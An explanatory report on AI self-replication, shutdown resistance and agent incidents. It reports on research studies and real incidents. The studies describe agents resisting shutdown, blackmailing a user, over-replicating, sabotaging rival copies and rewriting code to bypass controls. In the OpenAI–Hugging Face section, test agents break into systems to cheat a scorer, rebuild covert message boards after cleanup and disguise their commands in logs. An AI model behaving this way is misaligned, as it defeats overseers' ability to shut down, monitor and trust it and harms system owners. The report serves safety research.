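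New copies received some of what their parent had learned, including which targets remained. The agent also occasionally rewrote its own code after a failure, sometimes to get around a security control, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself. If a copy passed on such a change, the change would be a heritable difference that no human wrote. But nobody was removing copies in this experiment, so takedowns could not favour one version over another.

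### Fifteen TV boxes

All these worms needed powerful GPUs to run their models. Most of these GPUs are in data centres, where someone is likely to notice a worm using them. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), asked whether a worm could run on household devices instead, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

Researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model they wanted to run, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they divided the model among the boxes and each ran a small part of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

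*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 309-token answer, the average length at the start of Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, would take about 13 minutes. The researchers had set up the boxes themselves, so this part of the study showed that a model could run on such devices, not that it could spread to them.

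Cheap devices are slow but numerous. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, cites Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. This estimate is generous because Anthropic's boxes shared one local network, while boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over slower connections.

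### Eight emulated devices

Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They placed a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

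Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. The same gap between doing the steps separately and doing them together made RepliBench's scores hard to interpret. Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware was no longer much of an obstacle by itself, since a model with 9 billion parameters managed it on eight of nine types of device.

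Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

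Zhou and Freeman largely agree about the limits of the test. Saxton reports that they call the results an upper bound because of the open access, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Open access may be closer to reality than the rest of the experiment, since Kimwolf's operators got into a great many cheap devices. But a worm that found only some devices open would have to search for them, and every failed search would slow it down.

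华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a TV box. The test therefore showed that a capable model could direct the spread of a weaker one. A worm that ran entirely on household devices would need a model small enough to fit on them and capable enough to do the whole job, and none of the small models tested was that capable.

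| Study | Getting into the target | Installing the copy | Model that ran on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The agent already had access | The agent worked it out | The agent's own |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen agents | One planted weakness on a named server | The agent worked it out | The agent's own |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT agents | One planted weakness on a named server | The agent worked it out | A different, open-weight model |
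| Guan and colleagues | At least one planted weakness on every machine | Ready-made tools did much of it | None in the main runs; the agent's own in a separate test |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | No password | The agent worked it out | A different, much smaller model |

Air and colleagues' demonstration on three continents came closest to complete self-replication, because the agent broke into a machine, copied its own weights onto it and started a copy that did the same. But the agent needed a GPU server at every step and knew where to find the next target.

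### How soon, and how fast?

Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026, assuming small models keep improving at their past rate. Air and colleagues' results give some independent support, since Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy and its same-sized successor produced one in 13% of runs. But matching GLM-5.2 on a simplified test would not be enough for a model to spread among real devices. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

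They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. They haven't measured this, but the speed of the TV boxes makes it plausible, because 0.39 tokens a second is about 34,000 a day, and an agent may need many thousands to find a device and set up a model on it.

Slow growth can still mean a high R if copies last a long time. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. If copies then last 30 days on average before removal, and the rates of copying and removal stay constant, each copy makes about seven others. R falls below 1 only if the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days. Defenders would probably find that hard on devices that owners rarely update or check, since some machines were still infected with Conficker six years after its takedown.

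### Notes for the next copy

Another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments is the most relevant to whether agents could evolve. They asked a small model to set up a model on unfamiliar hardware, and let each agent leave notes for its successor. 华尔街见闻 reports that the model was Qwen3.5-9B, that the experiment ran for six generations, and that the notes included errors the agent had met and approaches it had tried. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and later generations, which had notes from earlier ones, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time.

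The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from inherited text, as did the changes in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. Arithmetic affected reproduction in that market only because the experimenters had tied reproduction to profit, but a self-copying agent has to set up a model on a new device to reproduce at all.

The improvement could determine whether a lineage survives. If each copy tried to install itself on two devices before its removal, and setup was the only step that could fail, a 45% success rate would give an R of 0.9, and the lineage would die out. At 84%, R would be about 1.7, and the lineage would grow.

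The notes provide a form of heredity, one of Lewontin's three conditions, without mutation or retraining. They also avoid much of the difficulty with harmful mutations, because an agent writes down what it learned instead of waiting for a helpful random change. Letting the small model query a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't improve its results. According to 华尔街见闻, the small model couldn't identify what to ask. The notes may have worked better because they dealt with problems that the same model had run into.

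However, this experiment showed inheritance and learning, not natural selection, so in Price's equation the improvement belongs in the transmission term. Selection would require separate lineages with different notes, some of which helped their carriers reproduce more. This could easily happen if copies on different kinds of device wrote down different lessons. The test also relied on the researchers' software to pass on the notes, which an agent spreading by itself would have to do reliably.

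The notes concerned installation, and lessons about surviving removal would be harder to pass on. An agent can describe what went wrong after a failed installation, but not after defenders delete it without warning. The remaining copies may have no information about why they survived, so their notes could omit the cause or give the wrong one. In that case, any improvement at surviving removal would have to come mostly from selection among differences the copies already had.

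## Do AI agents resist shutdown without having been selected for it?

Some AI agents do resist shutdown in tests. In 2025, several leading models got around their own shutdown to continue working on a list of maths problems. Clearer instructions stopped most of this, which suggests that the models were mainly trying to finish their work. But experiments in 2026 found that agents resist more often when a decision would lead to their own deletion. None of these agents came from a population that had been through takedowns.

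Whether agents already resist shutdown matters because selection can spread an existing tendency far more easily than it can produce a new one. If agents already avoid shutdown in some circumstances, an inherited instruction that makes them do so more often could spread through a population of copies, but only if the copies differ in that instruction.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can't play chess while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the point more generally in 2012, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the resulting argument in three steps:

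1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is one form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting what people want, could conflict with self-preservation. Staying on might help with one goal but be worse overall.

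A theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, answers part of this objection. It concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button, and it uses only the agent's overall preferences, however many goals go into them. A simplified version uses expected values. Suppose the future is worth U to the agent if it keeps running and P if it shuts down. The chance of shutdown is g if the agent leaves the button alone and f, which is lower, if it interferes. By interfering, the agent gains:

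(g − f) × (U − P)

This is positive whenever U is greater than P. If interference cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, and U is 10 and P is 4, the agent's expected value rises from 7 to 9.4. An agent that preferred shutdown would press the button itself. Only an agent with no preference would have no reason to press the button or interfere with it.

However, Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent could also value doing as it is told, and in the earlier example it would accept shutdown if it valued obedience more than the 2.4 it could gain. Researchers can't work out from the argument how much real agents value obedience, so they have to find out by experiment.

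### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research, whose replication tests the previous section described, ran the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance. Its researchers gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

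A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| What the prompt or test changed | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
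| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown came after the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The team concluded that the models had two conflicting orders and didn't know which took priority. The threat of replacement is the most informative part of the experiment, because a model with a strong drive to survive should have complied less often under that threat. A weak tendency to resist could still have gone unnoticed, since no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

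Gemini may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Failures were rarer after an advance warning, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them. The team found this by reading the model's reasoning, not by changing what the prompt said about testing.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog on patrol. The model sometimes acted to prevent shutdown when it saw someone press the dog's shutdown button. Clear instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

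A reader of Google DeepMind's report and one of its authors disagreed about what the report meant for Omohundro's argument. The reader said that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what the argument predicts, and that the models had merely given more weight to a clear order. The author replied that narrow reasoning about one task was enough to explain the results. The results didn't rule out a general habit of self-preservation acquired in training, but they weren't evidence for one either.

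The author seems right about the evidence, but narrow reasoning could be enough to keep a self-spreading agent running. Unlike a list of maths problems, a job such as sending spam has no end, so an agent doing it would always have unfinished work.

### Interrupting ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks. The researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through records of software work and observed how a model responded. Seven models received 63,000 requests in total, and could check a digital signature to confirm that each came from their operator.

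The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. Agents that didn't comply often wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. In all three sets, the rate was lowest when agents were told that the task had been cancelled. This fits the idea that agents resist to finish their work, because a cancelled task is no longer worth finishing.

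Suspicion also contributed to non-compliance. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 39% of the responses that didn't comply described the request as suspicious. In separate runs without a signature check, non-compliance on that benchmark rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

An agent can be right to ignore an unverified shutdown request. When the researchers planted such requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. But defenders carrying out a takedown would not have the operator's signature, so the higher rates are probably more relevant.

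Defenders also usually delete software without asking it to stop. An agent's response to a request may therefore matter less than whether it prepares for removal in advance, which Biyani and colleagues did not test. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports one mild example of such preparation from real work at OpenAI. An internal model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it completed the move to the new system by itself.

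Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment but that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The model's goal was apparently for its work to continue, and its users could see the means it used.

### Poisoned paths and human stories

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of creatures competing for food on a grid. Agents used energy as they moved and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompts described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

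In one test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed lethal poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials and that 33% means two out of six.

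The poison test doesn't clearly distinguish avoiding death for its own sake from avoiding it to finish the task. The models that always entered the poison made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. If so, an agent that refused to enter may have done so only because it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to habits that models absorbed from their training text, and the simulation's world of hunger, killing and death resembles many human stories. They tested this only indirectly, by describing the simulation as a game. In a test with two starving agents and no food, this cut GPT-4o's rate of attack from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. For some models, much of the apparent survival instinct depended on how the prompt described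 the situation. The result doesn't show whether these models were playing a different role or had stopped treating the deaths as serious.

Researchers at two University of California campuses found models protecting other models from shutdown. They offered a similar explanation, suggesting that models might be copying a human instinct to protect others, perhaps even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Testing this properly would mean comparing models trained with and without the stories, because changing a prompt doesn't remove them from the training data.

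### Copying under pressure

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested whether 21 agents would replicate without being told to. In one setting, each agent had to keep an online service responding quickly as demand rose. It could do this by starting more copies of itself, and the researchers counted how often it started more than the task needed. Across the whole study, over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency to replicate too much.

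The models differed widely. In ten trials each, Qwen-2.5-72B made too many copies every time and Claude Sonnet 4 never did, although both always fixed the service. Qwen models made excess copies less often when they reasoned before acting. Qwen3-8B, for example, did so 50% of the time with reasoning and 70% without.

Two changes to the instructions affected how often some models replicated. When told not to use the cluster's resources, o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial, and Qwen3-32B in 90%. Threatening the models with shutdown did not increase replication in any of the four, and cut o4-mini's rate to 30%. This is evidence against a simple urge to replicate when threatened, although a threat could also make an agent more obedient.

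Adding copies is an ordinary way to handle more demand, so most of this copying looks like excessive caution about finishing the job. But if an agent made extra copies on machines it had no permission to use, those copies would exist whatever its motive.

### Three copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one program. Each copy was told to translate it into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each model went through 120 four-hour runs.

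Copies of every model soon treated the others as deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, in some cases with code that Anthropic calls self-replicating malware. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some came only after one copy had used force.

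The agents were defending their assignments, and nobody had threatened to shut them down. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest between the languages and the losers gave up their assignments, which would be odd for an agent that wanted its own work to survive at any cost. The conflicting orders are the obvious cause, but Anthropic did not test this by varying the orders; it only compared different models. The result still shows that agents can invent ways to keep their own programs running and stop a rival's without being asked, as programmers did for Mirai's descendants.

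### When the agent itself is at stake

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of self-preservation and called their evidence weakly positive, but could not distinguish self-preservation from behaviour caused by the studies' dramatic scenarios. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *SurvAIval* by changing one feature of a scenario at a time.

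Researchers tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access to a system. Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. This broad measure includes protesting and then complying, but in 70% of those cases the person never got the outcome they needed.

When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, self-preservation blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. Agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, and cited the task in 12% under both conditions. When someone else could cover the work, the cases citing the task roughly halved, while those citing the agent's fate did not change. Agents therefore seem to be motivated by both their own fate and the task, and the two motives respond to different changes.

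Four comparisons kept the decision the same but changed what depended on it:

| Decision | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% when it would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or a person |
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% when a high score meant deletion | 5% when the score changed nothing |
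| Uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 54% when the memory held a clinic's only notes | 10% when it did not |
| Choosing what to remove in a cost cut | 51% when the agent would go | 64% when an ordinary tool would go |

The transcripts and the knowledge test are the best evidence here that agents sometimes protect themselves, because the goal of finishing the task can't explain the difference. The clinic's notes and the cost cut show that similar behaviour can be unrelated to the agent's survival.

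These results conflict less with Google DeepMind's than they seem to, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear order to shut down when it ignored the threat of replacement, whereas the simulated person in SurvAIval left the decision to the agent. An agent's concern for its own fate may affect its behaviour mainly when nobody has told it what to prioritise.

The agents' suspicion that they were being tested doesn't explain the results either. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote that they were probably in a test in at least 95% of the episodes for which the researchers had their reasoning, yet Kimi K3 still showed self-preservation in 29% of those episodes and Qwen3.8-27B in 48%. Telling agents outright that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

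Tests can also understate resistance when a model suspects it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe their 2025 experiments, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs in which it said the situation was a test.

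### Rising or falling?

Resistance seems to be falling among the largest models. Three recent models, Gemini 4 Argon (4%), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had the lowest rates in SurvAIval, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 64%. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 resisted, they argued or delayed, and never acted secretly or interfered with the shutdown. The recent models' real rates could be higher if they are better at recognising tests. The researchers couldn't check their reasoning for this, because they could read the reasoning of only three other models.

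Smaller models don't show the same improvement. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate, 61%, while its predecessor Haiku 4.5 ranked tenth. Haiku 5.5 mostly delayed, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which is often reasonable.

Training models for longer tasks could push the rate back up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that lets these models solve difficult problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

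Open-weight models matter most for self-spreading agents, because an agent can't carry the weights of closed models such as Gemini 4 Argon or Opus 5.5 with it. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average rate of non-compliance in Biyani and colleagues' tests. In SurvAIval, three other open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen3.5-9B, acted secretly in about half the cases where they resisted. Qwen3.8-27B ranked below the older Qwen3.5-9B for self-preservation, but it is three times the size, so the comparison can't show whether open-weight models are improving with each generation.

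## Has any AI agent been seen spreading in the wild?

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of an AI agent spreading from machine to machine by itself outside an experiment. News coverage still treats this as a future risk. In October, CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reported Anthropic's warning about small models. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) discussed the same warning at the end of that month.

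An AI agent spreads "in the wild" when it copies itself onto machines whose owners haven't agreed to take part. This definition excludes laboratory worms, such as the prototype Mogensen (2026) describes in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, as well as agents that people install on purpose and break-ins where a person picks each target.

Several real incidents have each come close in some way. For each, it helps to ask whether the software copied itself, whether the copies differed in ways they passed on, whether some variants survived removal because of those differences, and whether the survivors multiplied again.

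### Malware that consults a language model

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described several pieces of malware that sent requests to a language model while they ran. One of them, PromptFlux, had code for copying itself to USB drives and shared network folders. It also had a function that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it.

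If PromptFlux had worked, it would have been a worm whose copies changed without a programmer. But its developer was still testing it and had switched off a function for replacing its own code. Google found no sign that it could yet compromise anyone's computer, and disabled the assets connected with it. Any copies would all have lost the ability to rewrite themselves at the same time, because they relied on one company's model.

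Google also reported on PromptSteal, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. It used a model to write the commands for collecting documents, but it did not spread by itself.

PromptSpy, an Android program that the security company ESET reported in February 2026, is more relevant to persistence. It used Gemini to work out how to stop the user from closing it. Screen layouts differ between phones, so a fixed series of steps would often have failed. With Gemini, PromptSpy could find different ways to stay open on different phones, which is part of what a persistence drive requires. However, its developer had given it the goal of staying open. PromptSpy also did not copy itself, and ESET had not found it on any customer's device.

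### Worms in software registries

The Shai-Hulud worm copied itself on a large scale in September 2025 through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made code. It stole login details from developers who installed an infected package, then published infected versions of those developers' packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm.

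A second version appeared in November and infected about 800 packages. Stolen credentials turned up in more than 25,000 public code repositories. Unlike the first version, it tried to delete the user's files when it couldn't find credentials to use.

People wrote these changes between the two waves, as GameOver Zeus's operators had done after earlier attacks on their botnet. The second wave was a new release and did not grow from copies that GitHub had missed. Within each wave the copies were nearly identical, so removal had little variation to select from.

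AI had at most a small part in this. The security company Palo Alto Networks judged, with moderate confidence, that a language model had written some of the first version's code. In February 2026 another company, Socket, reported a similar npm worm with a component for rewriting the worm's code using a model. The worm's authors had left this component switched off, much as PromptFlux's author had. Perhaps they doubted that a model could rewrite a working program without breaking it.

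### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

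OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored answers so that they could make a cheated answer look genuine. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool, so the effort was wasted.

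According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

None of this was self-replication. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and the message board connected some of them. The program they installed on Hugging Face's servers relayed commands and results, and was not a copy of an agent.

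What happened after OpenAI's first clean-up looks more like the evolution of resistance. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, when one that couldn't find a file asked whether another agent had it. By 4 July, their activity had crashed the internal service where they left the notes. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and soon blocked the route they had used to gain control of it. Rebuilding the service also wiped this message board, though the people leading the response didn't yet realise how important it was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents in the new runs had set up another board by a different method and regained internet access.

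OpenAI started the new runs itself, so the agents that used the new technique were not the offspring of agents that had escaped the clean-up. The selection that mattered was by reward during training, not by removal. According to the technical report, the model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first board existed, and its training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate and for probing the systems around them. The model had probably learned the habit, so wiping the board couldn't remove it.

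Information also outlasted the agents that produced it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the July board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its computing budget ran down. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. According to the technical report, they didn't need to keep anything running on the compromised system because they could create new credentials as needed.

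This inheritance without copying is a problem for takedowns because defenders could stop every running agent and still leave behind the files that let the next one continue. Those files can come from an unrelated agent, even one with different weights.

The agents showed little concern for their own survival. Many believed they had ruined their chances by seeing an answer in a way the scorer would detect, and some agreed to experiments that could end their runs. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," according to Axios. Agents with a strong drive to persist would have been less likely to agree. Such risks can benefit a group, but this group's goal was a better test score.

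Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it quickly.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and soon began stopping the tests. On 20 July it disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but it found another version in light use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers the agents ran on, but it still took six more days to find the last version.

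### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba described a smaller incident in its report on ROME, a model trained to work as an agent. During training, the agent connected to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs available to it to mine cryptocurrency, both without being asked. Alibaba's cloud firewall issued alerts, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security breach. The team traced the activity to the agent by matching the times of the alerts to training records, then tightened security in the training environment and added training data on safety.

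The agent did not copy itself, so nothing could evolve. The incident is still relevant because a self-spreading agent would need computing power, and one that could earn money might rent machines instead of breaking into them. There is no evidence that ROME intended to do this.

### Agents that pay their own way

Some developers have built agents designed to support themselves, often using blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs stored on it can hold money and follow rules, and no single party can delete them. Language models are much too large to run on a blockchain, so an "on-chain" agent usually keeps its money and identity there and runs its model on rented machines.

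Spore.fun, which Hu and Rong followed, combined more of the ingredients of evolution than any other real-world case. It used protected hardware meant to stop even a machine's owner from tampering with the agent. But the project's software organised the copying, its developers could stop any agent, and the original agent's descendants had all stopped running within months.

Conway Research released a similar system, Automaton, in February 2026. An Automaton agent must earn enough to pay for its server and model, and stops when its money runs out. If it does well, it can pay for a "child" and write the child's first instructions. The developers describe the result as selection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that an agent running on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is not really independent. Whoever supplies the model or the machine can still stop the agent,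 even if a blockchain protects its money.

These agents also face bankruptcy more often than takedowns. That would favour agents that earn more or spend less, but it might not make them harder for defenders to remove.

### Four conditions, never together

| Case | Copied itself? | Did copies pass on differences? | Did removal favour some variants? | Did survivors regrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Its author built it to, but there were no known infections | Only if its author had switched on self-rewriting | No | No |
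| Shai-Hulud | Yes | Almost none; programmers made the changes between versions | No evidence | No; people released a new version |
| OpenAI's agents | No; OpenAI started the runs | They left no copies, but passed on notes and files | No | No; agents in new runs rebuilt the message board |
| Alibaba-linked agent | No | No copies | No | No |
| Spore.fun's agents | Yes, through the project's software | Yes, in their settings | Unclear, because luck and the market mattered so much | Briefly, then the line shrank |

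Shai-Hulud spread through other people's machines but could not change itself. OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves, but they found new methods when the old ones stopped working. The same software can have both abilities, since Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm copied itself and adapted its approach to each target.

### What specialists expect

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports a related survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) how much AI might help people build worms that destroy or encrypt data. The rounds ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 participants in each.

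Halstead and Righetti focus on what they call elite exploits, which attack widely used software, spread without any action by the user, and give the attacker a high level of control. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency in April of that year. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Most respondents agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the rest of building a worm.

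Survey respondents considered a scenario in which open-weight AI models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Compared with a scenario in which AI stopped improving, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first major attack, expected damage rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

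These figures estimate how much worse things might get if AI reached that level, not how likely it was to do so in 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They describe their damage estimates as order-of-magnitude guides. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

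The survey covered worms that people build with AI's help, which don't have to contain a model. Agents might also face a different bottleneck, because Guan and colleagues' worm didn't need a flaw that all its targets shared. An agent might therefore spread without an elite exploit, though probably more slowly.

According to the survey, individual hackers regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. If self-copying agents appear on the open internet, the first ones will probably also be released on purpose. Selection could then act on their copies, but the original goal of spreading would come from the person who released them.

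Some security specialists think this is further off. They told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One said that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly copy itself at present. That objection is convincing for the largest models but weaker for the small ones that Anthropic tested on household devices.

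### What public reports would miss

A large, fast outbreak would be hard to overlook, but a few copies of an agent on neglected machines might go unreported for a long time, either because nobody noticed them or whoever did kept quiet.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can happen before the public hears anything. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that alerted it.

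The incident might have stayed private if the agents had not broken into another company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

Even detailed investigations left gaps. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts of agents' work, about 1,300, that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the AI readers sometimes made mistakes. They studied the attack only up to 13 July. A month after they and OpenAI published their findings, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported many previously undescribed behaviours, using evidence the agents had left in public.

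The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents ran one command but made it look as though they had run another. They saw only small tests of this technique but could not rule out others. OpenAI stated in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two findings may refer to different records, but they are hard to reconcile from the published accounts.

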